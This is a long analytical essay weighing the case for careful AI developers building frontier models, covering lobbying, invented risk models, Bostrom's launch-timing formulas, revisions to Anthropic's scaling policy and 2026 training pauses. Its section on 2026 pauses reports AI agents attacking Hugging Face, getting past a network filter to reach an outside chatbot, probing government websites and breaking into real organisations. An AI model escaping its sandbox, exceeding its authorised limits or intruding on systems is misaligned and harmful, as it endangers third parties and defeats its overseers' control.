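| What would limit the pace? | Nothing yet, because Anthropic considered the idea too new to draft | A wait of perhaps 60–90 days before a much more capable model could help build its successors, and limits on capability growth without matching safeguards |

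*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the principles met "a chilly reception" outside the company. Some critics thought them too weak. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI said nothing in them would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar already had a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until federal rules were in place.

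The new Congress will not sit until January 2027, and Trump can veto what it passes. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the administration to do so. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so the majority that voters gave Democrats may not be enough to enact Amodei's proposals. The election may still do more for those proposals than his company's place at the frontier did.

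### Influence without building

When Amodei testified to the Senate in July 2023, he appeared alongside Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, academics who trained no frontier models. Bengio went on to lead the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in Britain. About 100 experts contributed to its first full edition in January 2025, and about 30 countries nominated advisers. The report gives governments a shared account of the evidence without recommending policies. A company selling AI products could hardly have led it, because foreign governments and rival developers would have doubted its neutrality.

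Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on his employer, and he has since briefed members of Congress. His decades of research on neural networks made him worth hearing whether or not he worked at an AI developer. But few people have that standing, and an unknown researcher may gain more influence by joining Anthropic than Hinton lost by leaving Google.

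Campaign groups have a better legislative record than their size would suggest. Three of them sponsored SB 1047. After Newsom vetoed it, he asked a group of academics for advice on regulating frontier AI, and their report helped shape SB 53, which he signed a year later. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 only days before the legislature passed it. A late endorsement from a company the law will regulate can be valuable, because it shows that compliance is possible. But by the time Anthropic endorsed the bill, others had done most of the work of writing it and finding votes.

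Governments also have their own experts at the British and American AI institutes, so officials don't have to rely on a developer's chief executive to find out what unreleased models can do. But the institutes work for their governments, so their advice can't be more independent than those governments are.

Outsiders have also often failed to influence policy. The 2023 letter calling for a pause did not lead to one. Hinton and Bengio supported SB 1047, but Newsom vetoed it. Nobody inside or outside the companies had won a federal safety law by December 2026.

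Outsiders mainly lack direct knowledge of unreleased models. When Amodei warned in September that AI had begun to speed up its own development, he was describing something he could see inside his company. Jacob Coxon's warning that month carried weight for a similar reason. Alberto thinks Coxon's resignation made safety a mainstream concern just before Amodei published his essay. Employees of any frontier developer, careful or not, can give such warnings, so the value of these warnings is a stronger reason to protect whistleblowers than to found another company.

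AI developers can also influence policy through political donations. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI regulation. An opposing group, Leading the Future, began in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A careful developer's donations may do good, but partly by offsetting money that the same industry produced.

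### Whether the seat changes the request

A company that builds frontier AI could lose access to governments by annoying them, and strict rules could hurt its products. In an early example from 2022, while the European Union was drafting its AI Act, OpenAI argued to officials that general-purpose systems like GPT-3 should not count as inherently high-risk. The text that the European Parliament approved the following June did not classify them that way. OpenAI was therefore more effective at seeking less regulation in Brussels than at seeking licensing in Washington, where Altman had called for it a month before the vote.

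Anthropic has asked for stricter regulation at some times than at others. In 2023 Amodei recommended a "testing and auditing regime" to the Senate, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. By 2025 the company was supporting laws that mainly required disclosure. Amodei explains that it was unclear in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have been burdensome while missing the real dangers. He also says that transparency felt like all that was possible. This second explanation is about what politicians would accept rather than what would work, and a company involved in policy discussions has a strong reason to attend to that.

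A modest request can still help if it is the most that politicians will accept. Suppose Congress has a 20% chance of passing a strong law and will otherwise pass nothing. A company circulates a weaker bill, which reduces the chance of the strong law to 10% but creates a 40% chance of the weak one. Circulating the weaker bill helps only if the weak law is worth over a quarter as much as the strong one. The weak law could even be worse than no law if it overrode good state laws or persuaded Congress that it had dealt with the problem.

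Some critics think a company with a stake in the rules should not propose them at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, often by requiring rivals to do what Anthropic already does. The American Conservative argues that new companies will struggle to afford to comply with the same rules. It adds that Anthropic is paying its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

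These objections apply more strongly to a company deciding the rules than to a company giving evidence. Legislators routinely hear from drug makers and airlines because those companies know things that regulators need to learn. Legislators can discount what suits the company and check the rest. A rule can also benefit both Anthropic and the public. If strict testing requirements keep out a developer that cannot afford to test its models, that may be a reason to subsidise testing, but it is hardly a reason to exempt the developer.

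Support for rules that cost the company money would be better evidence of good faith, and Anthropic has backed several. Its November proposals would let the government stop Anthropic's internal training, and Amodei wants developers to remain liable for harm even when they comply with the new rules. Anthropic's delay in training its next model is also about twice as long as its September lead over OpenAI. According to InfoCom, dozens of technical staff have moved to alignment, security and monitoring, with more than 100 others to follow. These are real costs, though small for a company of Anthropic's size. Anthropic also released new frontier models in November, as Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* points out, and went public.

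None of this shows what Anthropic's lobbyists will support when a strong bill has a chance of passing. Bullock had called the October draft reasonable. After the November essay, he said that the draft was the only federal bill the company had supported, and that it did not try to do what the essay describes. He doubts that this was an accident. In posts that Common Dreams reproduces, he predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong laws. To test this, he proposes that someone write the bill Amodei described and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it.

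## Which of these reasons survive if alignment is very hard?

Amodei's November principles would slow developers down and put outside evaluators inside their companies. That helps if time and inspection are enough to make AI safe, but otherwise every developer could obey a law based on these principles and the result could still be a catastrophe. None of the five reasons for building frontier AI assumes that alignment can be solved, but some are much weaker if it can't.

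A careful developer does the most good in the intermediate scenario, where alignment is difficult but careful work can achieve it. The developer may find a flaw that a rival would have missed, hold the model back and fix it. In the near-pessimistic scenario, it may find the same flaw, but research is too slow to produce a fix before a rival builds a similar system. Holding the model back then gives the world only some extra time, roughly equal to the developer's lead over that rival. In the pessimistic scenario no fix exists, so a careful developer that builds superintelligence gets the same result as a reckless one.

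The best plan Carlsmith knows of relies on luck or on help from AI systems, and he thinks any company on track to build superintelligence, including Anthropic, will make that bet or "something worse". The AI systems would have to make rapid progress in a field where researchers cannot try again after a fatal mistake. If he is right, the most careful developer will make much the same bet as its rivals, perhaps with somewhat better odds.

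### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers. The chance that a careful company leads when someone first builds superintelligence is 10% without a particular careful developer in the race and 35% with it. Without that developer, there is also a 20% chance that governments impose a halt in time, and the example assumes that a halt always prevents catastrophe. The four columns of risks below apply only if there is no halt.

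| Scenario | Risk under a careful leader | Risk under another leader | Average risk without the developer | Average risk with it | Chance of a halt at which it breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 40% | 70% | 67% | 59.5% | about 10% |
| Near-pessimistic | 90% | 95% | 94.5% | 93.25% | about 19% |
| Pessimistic | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | exactly 20% |

In the intermediate scenario, the average risk without the developer is 10% × 40% plus 90% × 70%, which is 67%. With the developer it is 35% × 40% plus 65% × 70%, which is 59.5%. There is an 80% chance of no halt, so the total risk without the developer is 80% × 67%, or 53.6%. If the developer's presence does not affect the chance of a halt, the total risk with it is 80% × 59.5%, or 47.6%, which is six percentage points lower.

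The developer's presence could make a halt less likely, perhaps because its safety reports reassure legislators or its weaker bill displaces a stronger one. The developer breaks even when the chance of no halt, multiplied by 59.5%, equals 53.6%, which happens when the chance of no halt is about 90%. The chance of a halt could therefore fall from 20% to about 10% before the developer did net harm.

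In the near-pessimistic scenario, the same steps give a total risk of 75.6% without the developer. Dividing this by 93.25% gives about an 81% chance of no halt, so the developer can reduce the chance of a halt by only about one percentage point before it does net harm. In the pessimistic scenario, any reduction does net harm.

The pattern reverses if the developer makes a halt more likely. Raising the chance of a halt from 20% to 25% lowers the total risk by three percentage points in the intermediate scenario and five in the pessimistic one. As alignment gets harder, the developer's effect on who leads matters less and its effect on the chance of a halt matters more.

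The 30-point gap between leaders in the intermediate scenario may be too large, since the Future of Life Institute's reviewers put Anthropic less than half a grade ahead of OpenAI. If the risk under another leader is 50% instead of 70%, the average risk is 49% without the developer and 46.5% with it, and the break-even chance of a halt rises to about 16%. Even in the scenario that suits it best, the developer could then lower the chance of a halt by only about four points, instead of ten, before its participation increased the overall risk.

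### Whether it matters who builds

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that it makes no difference who builds superintelligence. Lawfare quotes their claim that everyone on Earth will die if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" builds it with anything like current techniques and understanding.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives some of his reasons in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025). He says that developers' AI systems are "grown not crafted", which makes them unpredictable and hard to control, and that nobody gets a second try with superintelligence. These reasons apply to careful developers too, because they also train their models instead of designing them piece by piece, and they would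 also get only one attempt.

Soares wants an international ban on research towards superintelligence. According to MIRI's *The Problem*, the leading companies aim to build AI that can do anything a human can, and recent progress seems to have brought that goal within reach, so a ban might have to come soon. But Yudkowsky and Soares, quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*, say the situation "is not hopeless", because people can still prevent anyone from building superintelligence.

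They also seem to want superintelligence eventually. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reads them as favouring a treaty with no end date and then, after a very long delay, an attempt to build superintelligence with the help of genetically engineered geniuses. That would place them in an extreme version of the near-pessimistic scenario. They believe nobody can align superintelligence with anything like today's methods, which leaves open whether much better methods could work.

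The two scenarios have nearly the same implication for a developer deciding whether to build now. A commenter on *When AI Builds Itself*, an essay from Anthropic's institute, argues that who builds the AI can matter when the risk is moderate. But a developer that thinks doom is almost certain should stop racing, because stopping cannot make things worse.

A developer can reply that nobody knows which scenario we are in. If we consider the three scenarios in the example equally likely, and the developer's presence leaves the chance of a halt at 20%, its presence lowers the total risk by a little over two percentage points. That benefit disappears if its presence cuts the chance of a halt to about 17%. For someone who gives the intermediate scenario only a 10% chance and the other two equal chances, the benefit disappears at about 19%.

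So uncertainty gives a careful developer a reason to build, but little room for error. Six-sevenths of the benefit in the first case comes from the intermediate scenario, while most of the harm from losing a halt comes from the other two.

The calculation also uses the same probability of a halt in every scenario, which could be too high or too low for the harder ones. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher says he thinks the United States and China could agree not to build superintelligence once existing systems make the threat visible. That would make a halt more likely in the harder scenarios, unless the worst of them look harmless until very late, as Anthropic warned in 2023.

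Another possible benefit is delay, since a developer can affect when a catastrophe happens even if it is certain without a halt. Three more weeks for 8 billion people add up to about 460 million years of life, and governments would have that much longer to agree on a halt. Bostrom thinks a frontrunner that spends its lead on extra precautions is a relatively attractive kind of pause, because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a rival catches up. He adds that the rival might also agree to stop if the case for caution is very clear.

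But a developer can also bring the catastrophe forward. *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* says that Anthropic's participation in the race makes everyone die "sooner and with a higher probability". In the pessimistic scenario without a halt, the probability is already 100%, so Anthropic can't raise it, but it could still make the catastrophe happen sooner. Its past effect on investment and rivals may have brought the catastrophe forward by more than the three weeks or so that its September 2026 lead could have delayed it.

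The chance to delay would be a better reason to build frontier AI if the leading developer could get further ahead of its rivals. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* suggests that the first company whose AI begins to improve itself rapidly could get many years' worth of progress ahead. If that company were careful, it could then wait much longer before anyone caught up. But the prospect of such a large lead would make everyone race harder, and a less careful developer might win.

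Careful developers can also reduce misuse. A filter that stops a model from helping someone make a pathogen works whether or not anybody can align superintelligence. Anthropic listed misuse among the main risks even in its optimistic scenario. Misuse would remain a risk after a halt, because people would still have the existing models. Suppose misuse of those models had a 2% chance each year of causing a global catastrophe. Over a 30-year halt, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 45%. If better safeguards cut the yearly chance to 1%, the 30-year chance would fall to 26%.

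One developer could not achieve all of that reduction, since attackers will look for the least protected model that is good enough for their purposes. Preventing misuse is also a reason to protect models well, which does not require making them more capable. But unlike the other benefits of a careful leader, the benefit of preventing misuse does not shrink as alignment gets harder.

### When the careful developer causes the catastrophe

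In the example, joining the race makes a careful developer more likely to lead, and therefore more likely to build the fatal system itself. Carlsmith thinks there is a serious chance that Anthropic will cause, or play an important part in, the extinction or complete disempowerment of humanity. He says everyone who chooses to work there should face this directly. He thinks good intentions do not exempt the company, because race dynamics and other incentives can push it towards dangerous development just as they push its rivals.

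In the example, this risk grows as alignment gets harder. If the chance of a halt stays at 20%, the developer's presence in the intermediate scenario raises the chance that a careful company causes the catastrophe from 3.2% to 11.2%. The total risk still falls, from 53.6% to 47.6%, so the developer can say it is accepting a larger chance of causing the catastrophe to make one less likely overall. In the pessimistic scenario, the chance that a careful company causes it rises from 8% to 28%, but the total stays at 80%, so the developer has taken over part of the blame without saving anyone.

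Consequentialists think it does not matter who causes the catastrophe. But if people are specially responsible for what they do themselves, as Bernard Williams thought, the moral case for stopping gets stronger as alignment gets harder, because the developer has less good to weigh against its own part in the harm.

A company's reputation for taking safety seriously could add to the danger. Carlsmith worries that when people concerned about safety join a company, others may take this as an endorsement and trust the company more than they should. A government that trusted the company too much might inspect it less closely or see less need for a halt.

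### The argument from AI's benefits

A simpler reason to build superintelligence is that it could save many lives. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and without some radical advance in medicine, everyone now alive will die. In his 2026 paper, he considers what would be best for people alive today and leaves future generations to later work.

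Bostrom's first model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes people have 40 years left on average. If the launch goes well, new medicine keeps everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies immediately. Let *x* be the probability that it goes badly. Launching increases life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds when *x* is below about 97%. If success raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33%.

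In the invented example, the near-pessimistic scenario has a 90–95% risk, so under the first model, launching would be the better choice in every scenario except the pessimistic one.

The 97% threshold depends heavily on how much people value the distant future. A discount rate of 3% a year lowers it to about 44%, by the formula in Bostrom's appendix. If life after a successful launch were also twice as good as life now, the threshold would rise to about 72%.

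The first model also leaves out the option of waiting. In Bostrom's second model, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed fraction each year, but people continue to die of other causes in the meantime. The best time to wait, in years, is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the risk of launching today and *r* is the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ = 1/40 before a successful launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after it. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching immediately is best. For example, if the risk is 50% today and falls by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105 and the best wait is 9.4 years.

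*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best wait for many combinations of risk and progress, including these:

| Yearly reduction in the risk | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 95% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

In the near-pessimistic scenario, a halt would let research catch up, so the last two rows apply. With an initial risk of 95%, the optimal wait in those rows is roughly 5 or 15 years. Even then, the remaining risk would be one that many people would find appalling, about 19% with progress of 10% a year. At that point, another year of research would reduce the risk by less than two percentage points, while about 2.5% of people would die before they could benefit. In the pessimistic scenario, the risk stays at 100% however long researchers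 work, so the best choice under the model is never to launch.

Bostrom sums up his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers would move quickly to the point where they could launch, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He expects safety research to go fastest during this pause, because researchers would have the real system to study. This assumes that a developer can contain the system while studying it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so keeping a system in testing may not be much safer than deploying it.

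Carlsmith rejects the argument from benefits. He thinks it probably fails even for people who are entirely selfish or care only about the near term, because they would do better to wait at least a few years for safety research to improve.

Bostrom's second model often supports waiting. If the risk is 50% and research makes reasonable progress, the optimal wait is years. The case for a long wait is weaker when the risk is lower or research is slower. At a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the optimal wait is only eight months.

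Carlsmith and Bostrom also differ over whose interests count. Carlsmith cares a lot about the long-term future of civilization, which makes the case for waiting much stronger. Bostrom points out that his 2003 work showed even very long delays could be best if they lowered existential risk and future people also counted. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), which Bostrom cites among earlier work of this kind, found that risks of a few percent, far below 97%, could be a rational gamble for humanity.

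Haggstrom objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's calculation leaves out most of what people want, including their hopes for future generations. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He wants the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom's own results show why people might refuse, since the young and comfortable do better to wait, while the old, ill or poor have the most to gain from an early launch.

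Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. It would also give a careful developer little special reason to build frontier AI. About 3.6 million people die every three weeks, so any company that brought a successful launch forward by three weeks might save many of them. But a reckless company could make the same argument, and if rivals would launch anyway, most of the benefits would arrive without the careful company.

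### The five reasons in the hard scenarios

If nobody can align superintelligence in time, a reason for building frontier AI counts only if building it would make a halt more likely, bring the halt about sooner or help people make better use of it.

Replacing a rival does none of these things. In the invented example, if the chance of a halt does not change, having a careful developer in the race is worth six points in the intermediate scenario and one point in the near-pessimistic one. In the pessimistic scenario it is worth nothing. The fact that a rival would have built the same fatal system may explain why stopping alone would not save anyone, but it gives the developer no reason to continue.

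Safety research keeps more of its value. Anthropic said in 2023 that it wanted better techniques for making AI safer and better ways to measure how safe a system is. The techniques matter most in the intermediate scenario. Better measurement is useful at every level of difficulty, because it could help people recognise a hard scenario and convince others that they are in one.

In the near-pessimistic scenario, unfinished techniques are also useful if a halt gives researchers time to finish them. Carlsmith argues that many kinds of halt would do this. He does not want to rely entirely on a halt long enough to make technical progress unnecessary. But researchers would be working with existing models during a halt, so this is a reason to fund alignment research now and only a weak reason to train another model.

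Samin also separates the research from the company. He calls some of Anthropic's safety work very useful, mostly because it shows that alignment is not easy, but he thinks nobody should help the company make its models more capable.

The harder alignment is, the more valuable timely evidence of danger becomes. Evidence that leads to a halt a year after someone builds an uncontrollable system is useless. Raising the alarm too early can also do harm. Bostrom warns that if calls for a pause are ignored and no catastrophe follows, people may find the next warning easier to dismiss. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic's warnings may be unusually credible because it leads the industry, so it should use its "crying danger" points wisely.

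This leaves a developer with a difficult choice about how much evidence to wait for. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei complains that some of the least sensible people in the 2023–2024 debate called for extreme action without the evidence to justify it. Requiring such evidence makes sense if danger becomes visible gradually, but if the danger stays hidden until very late, a developer that waits for conclusive evidence may not have time to act on it.

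Binder points out that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because selfish actors who value their own survival should take larger gambles than would be good for humanity. Suppose a developer will launch superintelligence once it thinks the risk is below 15%. It waits while the risk is 30%, but launches after another company publishes a technique that cuts the risk to 12%. Everyone then faces a 12% risk that they would otherwise have avoided for the time being.

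The result could be far worse if alignment is very hard. A technique might lower the developer's estimate of the risk to 12% while the true risk stayed close to 100%. In that case, the practices most worth spreading are those that help developers stop, such as independent testing and clear conditions for halting, though even these help only if people act on them.

In the hard scenarios, influence over policy is most valuable if a developer uses it to ask for a halt. Laws on testing and audits may be enough in the intermediate scenario, but in the others they help only by leading to something stronger. In a passage that Lockwood quotes, Amodei writes that competition will make it harder for companies to focus on the risks of autonomous AI and that "the only solution is legislation", though he was not calling for a halt.

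Carlsmith recognises that frontier companies have strong incentives to resist a halt, because it would restrain them, but he replies that people inside them can still help bring one about. Both effects could be real, and the invented example depends on which is larger, but nobody has measured either.

A developer's technical knowledge could also help governments design a better halt. Bostrom warns that a ban could drive development into secret or military programmes. Capabilities could also jump as soon as the ban ended if chips and algorithms had kept improving in the meantime. He also fears that a temporary pause could become permanent. The world needs a permanent ban in the pessimistic scenario, but in the near-pessimistic scenario it would waste the solution researchers found during the pause.

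If alignment is very hard, most of the remaining value of building frontier AI comes from what a developer knows and how seriously others take its warnings. A company already at the frontier has much of that knowledge and credibility before it trains its next model.

| Reason | Intermediate | Near-pessimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Helps if the careful developer leads or restrains rivals | Worth very little | Worth nothing |
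| Safety research | Can solve the problem | Helps if a halt allows time to finish | Can at best show there is no solution |
| Evidence of danger | Helps developers find and fix flaws | Helps if it brings a halt in time | Helps if it brings a permanent halt in time |
| Spreading practices | Can make rivals safer | Helps if it makes developers readier to stop | Helps if it makes developers readier to stop for good |
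| Influence over policy | Can win useful safety rules | Helps if the developer seeks a halt | Helps if the developer seeks a permanent halt |

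## Would a developer that relies on these reasons stop when it should?

If alignment is very hard, a frontier developer may at some point have to stop training more capable models, as well as call for a wider halt. A developer that builds for the reasons discussed so far therefore needs to know in advance what would make it stop. Otherwise its reasons for training the next model will also be reasons for training every later one, including one that nobody can control.

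The replacement argument gives a developer no condition for stopping while any rival continues. In September 2026, seven other companies had models close to Anthropic's. If each independently had an even chance of stopping within a year, the chance that all seven would stop would be less than 1%. Joseph Rotblat could leave the atomic bomb project because his reason for joining concerned only one rival, Germany. A developer that fears whichever rival is least careful will normally have a reason to continue until a halt binds every developer.

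A developer with other reasons could set a condition for stopping. A company that builds models for safety research could stop when its existing models offer more than its researchers can study. A company that wants influence over policy could stop if that influence has not produced a law by a set date. OpenAI and Anthropic have instead tied stopping to where their competitors stand or to their own view of the risk.

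### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for safety. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

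OpenAI's promise gives staff a clear next step. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's racing model, keeping it would also make the winner safer, because a leader can take more care when the runner-up drops out. But OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies, and it has strong commercial reasons to find that none does. In September 2026, Anthropic was slightly ahead of OpenAI on the capabilities index and ranked first for safety, with a C+, but the two companies kept competing. OpenAI could fairly reply that AGI was not that close, or that a C+ is too low for a rival to count as safety-conscious.

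The promise does not apply if the leader is careless. It would also do no good in the pessimistic scenario, where OpenAI would be helping a careful company build something that nobody should build.

### The promise Anthropic removed

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy was more direct. It required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outran its safety procedures, according to a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In May 2025, Anthropic still described the policy as a public promise that it would neither train nor release a model that could cause a catastrophe, unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

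Version 3.0 removed that commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

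Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on its competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, which version 3.1 defines as models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or whose work has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. The table shows what Anthropic promises when it has such a model or will soon have one.

| Anthropic's position | Its promise |
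|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed those competitors' safety, and to delay until it can |
| Competitors are close and at least one cannot make such an argument | No promise to delay |

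In version 3.4, the current text, Anthropic says the delay in the first case lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The first two cases don't cover the third, where the replacement argument is strongest because a less careful rival is close behind. Anthropic has therefore promised least in the circumstances it gives as its reason for building.

The gap could soon matter. OpenAI was only about three weeks behind in September, so Anthropic could hardly have claimed clear evidence that nobody would catch up. METR's November study estimated that Anthropic was progressing 1.9 times as fast as a year earlier, close to the doubling in the policy. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR's researchers believed that much of the increase came from AI itself. METR's measure differs slightly from Anthropic's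 threshold, which compares progress with what the company would expect without much help from AI.

In the third case, if Anthropic goes ahead mainly because other developers would create much of the risk anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must still approve the risk report. The report must describe what the company has done to warn the public and seek regulation. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider pausing" in situations that the table does not cover, and in April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. But every company has that freedom, and outsiders can't use it to predict when Anthropic would pause.

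### Whether the old promise was worth keeping

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the idea of these policies in 2023 and later led Anthropic's rewrite. He says a voluntary pause was never one of the policies' core goals. He saw no plausible way for Anthropic to meet the highest safety levels in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting its models so severely that the effect would be similar. He thought either would be a mistake while others went ahead.

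Karnofsky also thinks a strict promise to stop can distort risk assessments, because if calling a model dangerous means stopping for years, the people who assess it are under pressure to call it safe. He expects a long period in which a company can't show whether the risk is low or high. Pausing alone during that period might persuade few people and look like a false alarm. He accepts that a unilateral pause could one day be the best way to warn people, but he doesn't want to commit to one in advance. He doubts that any voluntary policy could keep the risk low.

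Zvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and so made it harder for developers and governments to trust each other. He still thanks the company for announcing the change in advance. Other critics recall Anthropic employees telling them the policy bound the company, and say some people made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression, although it always kept the right to revise the policy. He has seen few specific examples of who promised what. Williams and Freund think honesty about constraints is better than retaining commitments a company would not follow.

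Even if the old promise was a mistake, removing it makes the next promise less credible. The timing matters more than blame. Karnofsky reports that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the most demanding safety levels within two years, and the company removed the requirement before it got there. If a developer can rewrite its stopping condition just before the condition becomes hard to meet, the condition is a guide to its behaviour only while compliance is easy.

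### What would change Amodei's mind

In November 2026, Amodei wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise does not depend on what rivals do, which makes it stronger than anything in the current policy. But he did not say what evidence would change the company's view, how sure it would have to be, or who would decide.

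Zvi sees no explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or of how the company would learn that it cannot and then stop. The problem is worse if dangerous models look safe until late, because Anthropic's confidence could keep growing until the point when it should stop.

The wording also does not cover the near-pessimistic scenario. Anthropic could sincerely believe that safe AI is possible after 20 years of research while training a system that will be dangerous in two years. A better promise would be to stop if the company no longer believed it could make the system safe before finishing it.

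Amodei's two other reasons for rejecting a pause in AI development are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that AI has great benefits. Zvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant developer and country joined. Anthropic would not stop even if it had no rivals if Amodei would reject such a pause. If he would support it, Anthropic could say so publicly now without weakening its position in the race.

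### How developers paused in 2026

OpenAI paused some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had suspended product-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says it delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. It did not publish an estimate of what it lost by pausing, but the frontier has recently advanced about half a point on the capabilities index every two weeks. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

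On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and, according to the Press Trust of India, said it would also pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI gave no end date and said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards, so OpenAI would decide when the pause ended.

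Just over a week after the September incident, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. OpenAI lost the benefit of a planned launch, but it evidently stayed at the frontier. In November it had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi rated as equal to Anthropic's best.

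In late July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, the company said it had halted external cyber tests and had paused for several weeks its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. It gave no figure for the cost, and it released Claude Fable 5.1 the next day.

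Anthropic's delays that autumn are better evidence, because no accident forced the best-known one, which postponed training from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic had said it could not promise to slow down alone, but it did so for a while. It held back the general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse were not good enough, and it limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as calling these delays "costly".

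These pauses show that both companies will give up some speed for safety. They are much weaker evidence of whether either would quit building frontier AI. Even a developer that would never quit has good reasons to pause after an accident, since another could bring lawsuits, new rules and resignations. Both companies kept their models, staff and customers, and each decided for itself when to resume. They also paused some of their work at about the same time that summer, so neither fell far behind the other.

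A harder test would be whether a company continues a pause after a rival overtakes it. Anthropic may face that test soon, because it says it will extend its six-week training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. If Anthropic's safety work has fallen short by then and OpenAI has moved well ahead, an extension would be much stronger evidence than the original delay that Anthropic would stop when it should.

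### Money, influence and the people who can say no

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record, raising $81 billion. On 30 November, when Amodei announced the training delay, the shares closed 15.9% higher, WPXI reports. Investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster, and some may have thought it made an expensive accident less likely. But they could still expect the model to arrive eventually. If Anthropic stopped for good, they would lose most of the future revenue they had paid for.

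Many employees have the same financial interest, because they are paid partly in shares. Someone whose savings depend on the next model may find it easier to believe, sincerely, that it will be safe.

The prospect of losing influence is a subtler pressure to keep building. A company that stops will gradually lose its knowledge of frontier models and its place in discussions with governments, so every reason for building becomes a reason to build one more model before speaking out. Suppose an alarm raised now has a 10% chance of leading to a halt, and one raised after the next model has a 15% chance because the company will have better evidence. If there is a 40% chance that somebody builds an uncontrollable system in the meantime, waiting lowers the chance of a halt in time from 10% to 9%. A developer that always thinks its next warning will carry more weight may keep waiting until a warning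 can no longer help.

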